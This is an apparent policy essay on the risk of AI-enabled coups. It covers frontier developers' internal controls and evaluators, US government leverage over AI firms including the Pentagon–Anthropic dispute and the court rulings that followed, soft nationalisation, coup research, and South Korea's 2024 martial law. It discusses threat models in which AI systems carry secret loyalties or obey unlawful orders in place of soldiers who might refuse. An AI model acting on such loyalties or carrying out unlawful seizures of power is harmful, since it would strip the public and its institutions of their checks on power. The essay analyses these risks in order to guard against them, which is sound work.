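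Rosenbacke and colleagues also point out that outsiders can currently ask, warn and publish, but can't stop anything. They ask whether evaluators can be independent if the company pays them or they answer to it. If the chief executive could end an evaluator's contract at will, the evaluator would be in almost the same position as an employee. Evaluators would be much better protected if only the board could end their contract and the contract allowed them to go straight to a regulator.

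| Arrangement | Does it cover internal use? | Does it cover misuse by executives? | Is it in force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Partly: it covers tampering by insiders, but its definition of catastrophe fits a coup badly | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act | Probably much as in California | Probably much as in California | No, it takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois's Safety Measures Act | Yes | Partly: auditors will also assess internal controls | No, it takes effect in January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
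| EU code of practice | Partly: a model that never reaches the market may fall outside it | Partly: it covers insider threats but doesn't name coups | Yes, for developers that signed it |
| Embedded evaluators | Yes, if their access includes unreleased models | Possibly, but they can only warn | Only as voluntary commitments |

Regulating companies instead of models could close the gap on internal use. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argues that models change too quickly to base rules on them. Rules for the company could cover all its models, whether internal or public, as well as its research practices and internal processes. Under his plan, developers could volunteer for certification by government-approved private bodies in return for protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse. This would suit a company that worries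 about being sued, but it would do less to restrain an executive planning a coup, who could decline to join or accept the loss of legal protection. Regulating the whole company would help more against coups if certification were compulsory.

### Whether leaders can remove their own safeguards

A chief executive who can order his staff to install a control can usually order them to remove it. Davidson and colleagues accept that a powerful leader could remove many of their proposed safeguards on the way to seizing power. The leader could hide his purpose by saying that the controls slowed research or that a rival was catching up.

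Anthropic's safety policy shows how a voluntary commitment can change under competition. In February 2026, in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic made the change publicly, and nothing suggests that it was connected to a bid for power. But a leader who wanted to weaken his company's controls could follow the same procedure and give the same kind of reason.

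Legal duties make such changes more visible without always preventing them. Under California's law, a large developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. An executive can still weaken the framework, because the developer writes it, but he can't lawfully do so in secret. Thirty days is also a long time if AI research is moving several times faster than it does today.

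Davidson and colleagues reply that a leader acting alone can't remove every safeguard. A government contract can require particular precautions, and the company can't change its terms without the government's agreement. A chief executive can't repeal a statute, dismiss a regulator, or take back a model's fingerprint once an outside auditor has a copy. Rosenbacke and colleagues see a progression in which a developer first publishes who can stop a decision, then signs a contract giving an outsider the power to stop it, and finally has to accept that power by law.

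This reply is convincing for safeguards that depend on someone outside the company, but those are a minority of the ones Davidson and colleagues propose. Approval rules, separation of duties and internal logs remain under the company's control unless a contract or law requires them. The outside party must also be willing to object. A government that wanted the company's AI for its own purposes might agree to drop a safeguard.

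Their other reply is that a leader might consider seizing power only when a clear opportunity appeared, and good controls could prevent one. For example, an executive who wanted a private, unrestricted model would first have to dismantle the controls. That would take time, alert his colleagues and force him to form a plan before he knew whether it could work.

Davidson and colleagues suggest that an executive might seize power only because the opportunity was already there, but they present this as a possibility and don't estimate how many power grabs begin that way. The possibility fits their view that most leaders would start with more modest aims, and people commonly abuse power they already have more readily than they set out to acquire it. Controls that remove the opportunity give little protection against a determined plotter. They are also weaker in a crisis, when an executive may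 remove them for sincere reasons and then find that he could seize power.

Davidson and colleagues also expect leaders to find it easier to remove rules that seriously slow down research than rules that are easy to follow, well established and clearly justified. They therefore want researchers to develop security measures that interfere little with the work. They think leaders have a reason to agree to strong protections now, while none of them knows who will be in a position to seize power. That reason will weaken once one company has a clear lead, so safeguards should already depend on other people's consent by then.

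A company can design its controls so that others are alerted if its leader removes one. For example, evaluators' contracts could require them to tell the board and a regulator the same day they lose access to a model. The chief executive could still cut off their access, but could not hide it from the board or the regulator.

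## How much power do governments already have over AI developers?

A law or government contract can stop a chief executive from removing a company's safeguards, but officials can also use their power over the company to get safeguards removed. In February 2026, the US Department of Defense gave Anthropic three days to drop its last two limits on military use of its AI. Anthropic refused, and the president ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. The government did this without a new law or a stake in the company.

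### From contracts to ownership

American officials have many ways to influence a developer without owning it. The table lists the main ones, roughly from mildest to most drastic.

| Tool | Who can use it | Must Congress or a court agree? | Does it give the executive control over the AI's instructions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement | Any agency that buys AI | Congress provides the money, and suppliers can sue afterwards | Partly: an agency can insist on terms, but the company can refuse to sell |
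| Export rules | Mainly the Commerce Department | No, under powers Congress has already granted | No, though the threat of a restriction gives officials leverage |
| Security clearances | The Defense Department and other agencies | No, and judges rarely overrule a refusal | No, but they determine who may inspect classified systems |
| Emergency production orders | The president and departments he authorises | Not for each order, but Congress must keep the law in force and companies can sue | Unsettled |
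| Equity stakes | The administration, if it has money it may spend this way | Congress must have approved the funds | Only if the shares or a side agreement give officials enough say |
| Direct command | Officials with authority from Congress or, in rare cases, the Constitution | Usually Congress | Yes |
| Ownership | The government | Congress must authorise and fund it, and courts can rule on compensation | Yes, once officials choose the managers |

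Officials use procurement more than any other power they have over AI developers. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services allow "any lawful use". A company can turn down such a contract, but one that earns much of its income from the government may feel it has no choice.

No federal law requires a licence to train or release a frontier model. An executive order of June 2026 rejected licensing and set up a voluntary 30-day process for giving the government access to new models before release, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* Several AI executives reportedly believe that officials expect them to take part whether or not the law requires it. The Commerce Department has stronger powers over exports of chips and other technology, and Congress has exempted most of the department's export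 decisions from the usual court review.

Security clearances determine who can examine AI inside classified systems. If the executive branch refuses to clear outside auditors or legislators' technical staff, they can't check whether a military model is secretly loyal to someone. Members of Congress don't need clearances themselves, but few of them could check a model without expert help.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to prioritise orders for national defence. Presidents have mostly used it for physical goods, such as strategic minerals and, during the COVID pandemic, medical supplies, as jhallard notes in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* President Biden used it in a 2023 executive order to make developers of powerful models share their safety-test results, but President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025. Forcing a company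 to retrain its AI to obey orders it now refuses would go much further. The government could argue that this was only an order for a product, and the company could reply that it doesn't supply that product.

The Trump administration has also taken a stake in the chipmaker Intel. It paid with grants that Congress had already approved, so Congress never voted on the stake itself. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, both the libertarian senator Rand Paul and the Senate's Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, have criticized the administration's interventions in business.

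In the best-known attempt at direct command, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary in 1952, during the Korean War, to take over the country's steel mills and keep them running through a threatened strike. The Supreme Court ruled in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that neither Congress nor the Constitution gave him the authority to do this. Taking full ownership of AI developers would also require the government to pay fair compensation, and investors valued Anthropic alone at about $2 trillion when its shares began trading.

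The most drastic forms of state control therefore have the most safeguards. A president needs Congress's approval to buy an AI developer, and will probably face a challenge in the Supreme Court if he takes one over by decree. But he can usually refuse a clearance, restrict an export or call a chief executive without anyone else's approval.

### Soft nationalisation

In *Soft Nationalization*, Cheng and Katzke (2024) defined soft nationalisation as a process in which the government gradually gains control over AI developers by using one policy lever after another. They listed 13 groups of levers, which included monitoring a developer's daily operations, vetting its customers, restricting where its key staff may work and directing its research. The levers also included buying shares, so the definition is slightly wider than control without ownership.

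Cheng and Katzke expected the government to combine these levers as it grew more worried about national security, and to nationalise developers only as a last resort. They argued that American policymakers generally favour competition, and that several of the companies controlling frontier AI were worth more than $1 trillion each. They also argued that these companies had integrated their AI laboratories so deeply into the rest of their business that a takeover would meet enormous legal and political resistance.

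A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Soft Nationalization* argued that these obstacles would matter much less if the government became very worried about superintelligence. The authors replied that officials would probably take two to five years to become that worried and would try milder measures in the meantime. They also thought officials mainly wanted control over uses of AI that affect national security, such as weapons and hacking, and could get it without owning anything. But the government may not have two to five years if AI research speeds up sharply.

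By mid-2026 The Cairo Review considered soft nationalisation to be under way. It predicted that the government would first seek information about models and computing power, then a say over risky training and releases, and then closer involvement in developers' work through classified projects. It thought outright nationalisation would become a serious option only if these steps failed or a crisis struck.

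An incident involving Anthropic's model Fable 5 already resembled the second step. Anthropic had judged the model ready for public use, but the government temporarily restricted access to it because officials believed someone had found a way around its safeguards. Amazon's cloud division had reportedly alerted them. Anthropic said the problem was limited and didn't justify broad restrictions, and the government published no evidence. It was unclear who had the authority to decide, and officials, intelligence agencies and companies seem to have improvised.

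A power like this could prevent a disaster. But a president who can have a model withdrawn without showing his evidence can also use that threat to get something else he wants from the company.

### What the Pentagon demanded from Anthropic

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) is the most detailed public account of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's AI model, Claude, since 2024. The usage policy for the Pentagon had fewer restrictions than the commercial one and allowed offensive cyber operations, but it prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. With those limits in place, the Pentagon granted Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, awarded it an agreement worth up to $200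 million.

That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two prohibitions. Amodei, its chief executive, argued that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law hadn't anticipated, and that Claude wasn't yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous weapons. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

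Both limits bear directly on coups, because a leader could use mass surveillance to find his opponents and autonomous weapons to replace soldiers who might disobey him. But the argument from reliability would lose its force once AI became good enough to run an army, just as the danger of a coup increased. In a January 2026 essay, Amodei gave a more lasting reason when he called for firm limits to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism".

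Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government didn't dispute, Hegseth praised Claude and called the company's concerns understandable. But he said that the Pentagon had many other suppliers, which had never raised such concerns and would never have a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from government work, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The judge, Rita Lin, pointed out that the first threat treated the company as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential to national security.

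Anthropic feared mass surveillance of Americans and autonomous weapons that work without human involvement, but Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the military had no interest in either and called such surveillance illegal, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The two sides therefore disagreed less about what the military should do now than about who could change the rules later. The next defense secretary could disregard Parnell's statement, but changing a contract would have required Anthropic's consent.

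### What followed the refusal

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. He threatened the company with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it didn't cooperate during that period. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Within days, the Treasury, the State Department and other agencies began cutting ties with Anthropic.

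More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. The company estimated that the measures could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026 alone if they stood.

Meanwhile, the negotiations continued. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, relying partly on a memo in which Under Secretary Emil Michael called it a hostile company and an unacceptable threat. The next day Michael emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" to a deal. By April White House officials were discussing cooperation on Anthropic's new model, Mythos, and news outlets reported that the National Security Agency had begun using it. The government still wanted Anthropic's models, which gave the company some bargaining power.

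Within hours of the break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the Pentagon. This shows how quickly the government could turn to another supplier. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei dismissed the agreement's safeguards as "safety theater", but he was criticising a competitor, so his opinion is weak evidence of how good the safeguards were.

Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a court brief supporting Anthropic, and four technology trade associations filed another, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. So some staff at rival companies were willing to defend Anthropic's right to refuse, even as OpenAI's management took the Pentagon's business.

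### How the courts ruled

Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. In California, Lin blocked the measures on 26 March and ruled mostly for the company on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond first. The government conceded that no law supported Hegseth's ban on contractors doing any business with the company.

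Lin also found that Anthropic didn't fit the legal definition of a supply chain risk. The law in her case, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, concerns the danger that "an adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. She read this as covering secret attacks, not a supplier that openly insists on contract terms. But she rejected Anthropic's argument, based on the steel case, that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers by ordering agencies to stop using its products. She said the company hadn't shown that he clearly lacked that authority.

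The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, reached the opposite result on 25 September. It was considering 41 U.S.C. § 4713, a 2018 law that covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority thought Anthropic had manipulated Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks. The majority judged manipulation by its effect on the product, even if the company had no bad motive.

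Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon reasonably feared that a critical defence system might "fail to engage" as expected. He also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI policy. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that contractors would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being called a national security threat, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

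The two rulings can both stand because they apply different laws. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* notes that the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic remained in force, while a permanent injunction issued in California protected the company from the broader measures. The Pentagon could keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, but the government couldn't carry out the president's ban across all agencies.

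On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that could reach any government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). On 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, with the request still undecided, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

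### Whether a company can refuse a government

Anthropic refused the government and survived, and nine months later it raised a record sum on the stock market. Smaller companies might not survive a similar refusal. Anthropic had large private customers, money for two lawsuits, and a model the government still wanted. A developer that sold mainly to the military would have found the same threats much harder to resist.

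But Anthropic's refusal didn't stop the Pentagon from getting AI without the company's limits. Even Lin, who ruled for Anthropic on most points, wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose its supplier. A complete victory in both courts would protect Anthropic from punishment, but the government could still buy a less restricted model elsewhere. This supports Davidson's worry that competition weakens developers' bargaining position.

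Anthropic also couldn't enforce its limits once it had delivered Claude, because it couldn't see the Pentagon's requests, change the model or switch it off. So it had a contractual right but very little of what Rosenbacke and colleagues call control. If officials had secretly used Claude to spy on Americans, the company might never have found out.

A refusal that engineers train into the model would be much harder to ignore, because it would still work after delivery. The D.C. Circuit's ruling makes this protection riskier for a company to offer. If the Pentagon can treat trained restrictions as manipulation, a developer might lose its military contracts for training a model to refuse to help with a coup. The government could hardly object to that refusal in principle, since it asked only for lawful uses and a coup is unlawful, but it might say that it couldn't rely on a model that judged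 for itself which orders were lawful. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article by CCIA, one of the trade associations that had supported Anthropic, criticised the ruling for increasing contractors' uncertainty.

### A private veto or a check on the president

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. On this view, command of the armed forces belongs to the president voters chose, not to Dario Amodei, whom nobody elected. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a Trump-aligned think tank, made a more moderate version of the argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026). He accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but thought Lin had underestimated the uncertainty created when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military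 uses.

Two incidents give this reading some support. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon at a December 2025 meeting that it would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the company's limits. An Anthropic executive also asked another contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation, though Amodei later confirmed that the company had no objection. If an army needs a company's permission in the middle of a battle, that company has a dangerous amount of power, even if its current leaders mean well.

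The government also feared that Anthropic might secretly alter a future version of Claude to reflect the company's own moral and political views. This is essentially the fear of a secret loyalty, which people who worry about corporate coups should take seriously. But the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings outsiders can't fully inspect, so the danger is a reason to audit every supplier. Excluding the one that objects openly would do little, since a company planning a coup would more likely agree to everything and hide its intentions.

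On the other reading, Anthropic's refusal was a check on the executive. "All lawful uses" is a weaker limit than it sounds, because the government's own lawyers first decide what is lawful, and the law may not yet cover what AI makes possible. By keeping its two limits, Anthropic made public a demand that might otherwise have stayed hidden in a classified contract. Its refusal also gave judges a chance to examine the government's conduct.

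The facts fit this second reading better for the models already in use, because Anthropic couldn't interfere with them and had offered to help replace them. Refusing to sell something gives a company much less power than a veto would. The first reading becomes more convincing if a military depends so heavily on one company that it can't replace that company's AI. Under either reading, a company's contract is not a good way to set permanent limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, because the company's next chief executive could give them up. If Congress wrote those limits into law, they would bind every supplier and the president.

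### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026, four days after the D.C. Circuit's ruling, Trump signed an accord on superintelligence with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it.

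An external auditor could become an independent check on a company's leaders, depending on who appoints and pays the auditor, what the auditor may inspect and who receives the findings. Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord. If the auditors' findings go only to that person, the president will learn more about the companies, but Congress and the public won't learn what the president wants from the companies. The accord also doesn't restrict the government's use of AI, so it does nothing directly to prevent an executive coup.

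On 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a new Super Intelligence Force (Gizmodo, *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar*, 2026). An intelligence chief could help counter a corporate plot because his agencies have secure facilities and experience catching spies. But Clayton works for the president, so he would be a poor contact for anyone reporting a plot by the president, and his appointment increases executive influence without adding an independent check.

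Government testing of new models has the same weakness. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models that developers submit voluntarily, belongs to the Commerce Department, which is part of the executive branch. Its tests could reveal dangerous capabilities that a company had concealed, but they would do more to prevent an executive coup if legislators from both parties also received the results.

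### Bills that mention nationalisation

Congress has discussed nationalisation mainly as something to study. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would have the Energy Department test advanced AI and draw up options for Congress, possibly including nationalisation, in case superintelligence seemed likely. According to The Cairo Review, a later draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn also refers to "potential nationalization or other strategic measures". The Cairo Review treats this as an early sign of contingency planning, not an immediate policy.

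A study of nationalisation wouldn't give the president new power over a developer. It could even strengthen Congress, because legislators who had compared the options in advance would be less likely to accept whatever plan the White House produced in a crisis. But the Energy Department belongs to the executive branch, and it might leave out options that limit the president. Congress could guard against this by also asking its own auditors or an outside body for a plan.

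Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal to take half the stock of the largest AI companies would go much further. Half the votes might let the government choose directors, so the law would need to specify who casts them. If the president's appointees cast them, he would have a lawful way to replace a chief executive who refused him. Giving the votes to an independent trustee, or barring their use to influence how the AI behaves, would reduce that danger.

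A separate Senate bill would require large companies that supply AI to the Pentagon to report incidents. Those reports would do little to protect the public from an executive coup if they went only to the Pentagon. If a congressional committee also received them, it might notice that a military AI system had followed an order it should have refused.

### China's other means of control

China has less need to take over its AI developers because the party and state already have many ways to direct them. The Cairo Review calls this approach "state steering" and lists its tools as party channels, cybersecurity reviews, mandatory model registration, government purchases, partnerships with state-owned firms and the allocation of computing power. In military AI, official policy gives the state final authority without requiring every leading developer to become a state enterprise.

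China's leaders also have reasons not to take full control. Chinese AI developers rely on talented engineers, private customers and open research, and a takeover might drive away the people who make the companies valuable. A 2025 law reaffirmed the importance of private business to China's economy. The Chinese government can compel cooperation more easily than the US government can, but orders alone can't keep a company at the frontier.

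This extensive control makes a corporate coup less likely in China, because a company leader would struggle to gain power without the party noticing. It does little to stop a ruler from using AI to free himself from the rest of the party. A Chinese developer that refused a military demand, as Anthropic did, could not expect a court independent of the Communist Party to hear its case.

### Whose consent state control requires

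In the United States, state control is more likely to lower the total risk of a coup when someone outside the executive can stop officials from misusing it. Past approval from Congress isn't enough, because Congress gave it without knowing how a president would use the laws. It passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 and the two supply chain laws in the early 2010s and 2018, before anyone could have used them in a dispute over frontier AI.

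One of the supply chain laws gives Congress a role. It required Hegseth to explain to several committees which milder measures he had considered and why they wouldn't work. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, he sent six identical letters without this explanation, and Congress asked for no further information. A stronger law would make an order of this kind lapse after a few weeks unless Congress voted to continue it. Legislators could then block the order by doing nothing, whereas now they have to act, and probably overcome a presidential veto, to reverse it.

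The courts did more, but at very different speeds. Lin blocked the measures 27 days after Trump announced them. The D.C. Circuit took 200 days to decide its case, even on an expedited schedule, and in April it refused to suspend the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic in the meantime. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference in military procurement during a war. They left out the public's interest in what the military's AI will refuse to do. If automated research speeds up progress as much as Davidson thinks it might, a ruling that takes 200 days could concern AI that the military has already replaced.

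Judges can also rule only on disputes that someone brings to them. If Anthropic had quietly accepted the Pentagon's terms, no court would have examined them, and few people outside the government would have known that the two limits were gone. Several other suppliers may have accepted similar terms without public argument. Congress could require the Pentagon to tell a bipartisan committee whenever it gets a restriction on military AI removed, so that oversight wouldn't depend on a company being willing to challenge the Pentagon.

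## Would soldiers, officials, courts and AI systems refuse an unlawful order?

The Pentagon and Anthropic argued over limits on military AI before anyone had ordered it to do something unlawful. Those limits matter most once someone gives such an order. So far, unlawful orders have always gone to soldiers or officials, and research on coups suggests that their response depends heavily on what they expect everyone else to do.

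### What makes soldiers join a coup

In *Seizing power*, the source for Davidson's account of how plotters win, Singh studied 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and drew on 300 hours of interviews with coup participants. He treats a coup as a coordination game, in which "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing" (quoted in Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*).

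Singh tested this theory against two others: that the stronger side usually wins, as in a battle, and that the more popular side usually wins, as in an election. According to *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017), he found both theories inadequate. Most of the Ghanaian officers he interviewed said their political beliefs had little to do with which side they chose. Generals who led coups succeeded more often than junior officers because they had more influence over what other soldiers believed. In the Soviet coup of 1991, the plotters had much more military power than Boris Yeltsin, but his supporters spread the story that soldiers were deserting the plotters in great numbers. The plotters came to doubt that their own troops would obey and called off the attack on parliament.

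Orbach accepts Singh's theory but thinks Singh takes it too far. Seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from Ghana. In Germany in July 1944, soldiers admired Hitler so much that both sides assumed nobody would follow the plotters while he was alive. In Turkey in 2016, the plotters seized a television station, but President Erdogan reached the public through an aide's phone and angry crowds surrounded the tanks. Soldiers' convictions and civilians' actions can therefore matter more than Singh allows.

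A robot doesn't have to guess which side will win, so a false victory broadcast wouldn't change whom it obeys unless its designers had programmed it to obey whoever seemed to be in charge. But obedient robots could change what the remaining human soldiers expect. Suppose that each soldier will join a coup once he expects 40 per cent of the army to join. In an all-human army, the plotters have to bluff to create that expectation, but they wouldn't need to if 40 per cent of the army were robots that everyone knew would obey them. The risk of a coup could therefore rise sharply while most of the army is still human.

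### What counterbalancing does

Rulers who fear a coup often create a presidential guard or an armed police force outside the army's command. De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d'état*, tested this counterbalancing with data on security forces in many countries and sixteen case studies. She found that coup attempts were less likely to succeed against rulers who used it, mainly because some soldiers had an incentive to resist, and much less because the plotters struggled to coordinate several forces. A presidential guard, for example, has a reason to fight if it expects a new regime to demote or disband it (The Strategy Bridge, *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*).

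Counterbalancing didn't reduce the number of attempts, though, and the odds of an attempt rose in the year after a ruler created a new force. In *6+1 Questions*, De Bruin (2021) describes the data for her later book, which cover 110 countries over fifty years, and argues that new forces breed resentment in the army and make a coup attempt more likely to turn into a civil war. She couldn't rule out that rulers create new forces because they already expect a coup. New militias and intelligence services were associated with more attempts in the following year, but new presidential guards and militarised police showed no significant effect.

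Gassebner, Gutmann and Voigt (2016), in *When to Expect a Coup D'État?*, describe a plotter's choice with a formula that helps explain why attempts don't fall. If *p* is the chance of success, *B* the payoff from success and *C* the payoff from failure, the plotter acts when

*p* × *B* + (1 − *p*) × *C*

is greater than the value of leaving things as they are. Suppose that success is worth 100, failure −100 and the status quo 0. The plotter then needs a better than 50 per cent chance of success. If a new presidential guard takes money and status away from the army, the status quo may be worth only −20 to its officers, and a 40 per cent chance is enough. So a guard that cut the chance of success from 55 to 45 per cent would make coups fail more often without deterring anyone.

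Bringing robots into an army could also provoke an ordinary coup, because officers who expected to lose their careers to machines under the president's command might act while they still had troops. Rival forces are less likely to protect against coups if they are made up of robots, because that protection depends on people who fear losing their positions. Robot forces would resist each other's coups only if their designers had trained them to or their human commanders ordered them to.

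### Which causes of coups hold up

Researchers have proposed about a hundred causes of coups, but a cause may look important only because of the other factors a study includes. Gassebner and colleagues therefore tested 66 factors in many combinations, running more than three million regressions on monthly data from 164 countries between 1952 and 2011. They counted a factor as robust if more than 90 per cent of the distribution of its estimated effects lay on the same side of zero.

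Most factors failed the test. Among those that passed, slow economic growth, earlier coups, political instability and repression were associated with more coup attempts, while secure property rights and democratic neighbours were associated with fewer. Democracy and national income weren't robust predictors, and neither was any characteristic of the military, including counterbalancing. This fits De Bruin's finding that counterbalancing doesn't reduce attempts. But the test is very strict, so a factor that fails it may still matter, and the results show only correlations.

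The study's result for democracy does not necessarily contradict Davidson's view that mature democracies almost never have military coups, because the study counts any country as a democracy if it holds contested elections and the losers leave office. That includes very new democracies. Gassebner and colleagues also cite evidence that democracy has more effect on whether coups succeed than on whether anyone attempts them.

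We can learn little about executive coups from these statistics. Gassebner and colleagues count only attempts to unseat a sitting leader, and De Bruin says her book covers traditional military coups in countries where norms against coups are weaker than in the United States. Counterbalancing is also a way to protect rulers. A guard that answers only to the president may save him from the army but also make it harder for anyone else to remove him.

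### South Korea's night of martial law

South Korea provides better evidence about an executive coup in a rich democracy. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law at 10.27 p.m. on 3 December 2024, and soldiers and police blocked the National Assembly. At 1.02 a.m. the lawmakers who got inside voted to end martial law. Yoon's cabinet lifted it about six hours after he declared it.

*The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* (Won, 2025) describes several officers who slowed President Yoon Suk Yeol's attempt to impose martial law in South Korea in December 2024. Colonel Kim Moon-sang, who controlled access to the airspace over Seoul, refused three times to let the army's helicopters through because nobody would clearly explain the flights. Won estimates that he delayed them by 40 minutes, about a quarter of the time between the declaration of martial law and the National Assembly's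 vote to lift it. All seven members of the counterintelligence command's legal office objected to an order to seize the election commission's servers. The army's 1st Corps sent no troops after its legal director called an order illegal, though other corps did send troops.

Other soldiers went where they were told but did little when they arrived. A lawmaker quoted in The Korea Times (2024) said the servers stayed in place because of the troops' "passive resistance". Lieutenant General Kwak Jong-geun, who led the army's special forces, testified that Yoon had told him by phone to drag people out of the Assembly (The Korea Times, 2025). According to Asia Business Daily's *Phone Call Revealed at National Defense Committee*, Kwak said he thought the operation was wrong, so he stopped it without telling the president. The former defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun, denied that anyone had given such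 an order.

It is sometimes hard to tell who refused. Won praises Colonel Cho Sung-hyun for telling his troops not to cross the bridge to the Assembly. But in August 2026 a special prosecutor charged him with taking part in the insurrection, according to Asia Business Daily's *Do Not Cross Seogang Bridge*. The prosecutor said Cho had sent troops towards the Assembly with batons and had not immediately withdrawn them when his commander told him to remove lawmakers. An earlier special prosecutor had judged his response passive or even a refusal, and had not charged him.

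The national police chief, Cho Ji-ho, obeyed an order to block the Assembly, but Financial News (2025) reports his testimony that he had decided not to follow an order to arrest lawmakers because it felt wrong. The Constitutional Court later removed him from office for carrying out orders that he clearly knew were unlawful, according to Star Tribune's *South Korea's Constitutional Court removes police chief over martial law involvement*.

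Some people obeyed. Weeks later, Yoon's bodyguards used barbed wire and practised forming human chains to stop investigators from arresting him (The Straits Times' *Top court upholds South Korean ex-president Yoon's 7-year jail sentence*). Soldiers had also flown drones over Pyongyang in October 2024. Prosecutors argued that Yoon wanted to provoke North Korea and create a pretext for martial law, while his lawyers say the flights were a response to balloons from the North. On 4 December 2026 an appeals court sentenced him to 23 years in prison in that case, down from 30 (Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years*). If the prosecutors are right, human soldiers offered little protection when the order was secret and seemed to have an ordinary military purpose.

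The Assembly's vote alone might not have ended the attempt. An officer testified that he heard Yoon tell a commander to keep trying to enter the building even if the vote passed, and that Yoon said he could declare martial law two or three more times (Asia News Network, *Former South Korean president Yoon considered 2nd martial law declaration*). An earlier president ignored a similar resolution in 1952 (ICONnect, *Testing Democratic Resilience*).

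The courts acted too late to protect the Assembly that night, though their rulings may deter the next president. The Constitutional Court unanimously removed Yoon from office in April 2025, four months after he declared martial law. The translated verdict in *SPECIAL NOTE* holds that judges may review a declaration of martial law even though it is a highly political decision. A criminal court sentenced Yoon to life in prison for insurrection in February 2026, and he has appealed.

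### Which of these checks automation could remove

| Check in South Korea | What people did | What an automated replacement might do |
|---|---|---|
| Airspace control | A colonel demanded a reason for the flights | Approve the flights at once, unless its rules require a reason |
| Military lawyers | Some called the orders illegal | Supply arguments for the orders, if it serves the commander |
| Troops at the Assembly | Commanders stalled and soldiers avoided violence | Clear the building before the vote, if it obeys |
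| Police | They blocked the building, but their chief didn't carry out the arrest order | Carry out both orders, unless its rules forbid them |
| Legislature | Lawmakers got inside and voted | People would still vote, if robots let them in |
| Courts | Judges removed and convicted the president | People would still judge, but might need machines to enforce their rulings |

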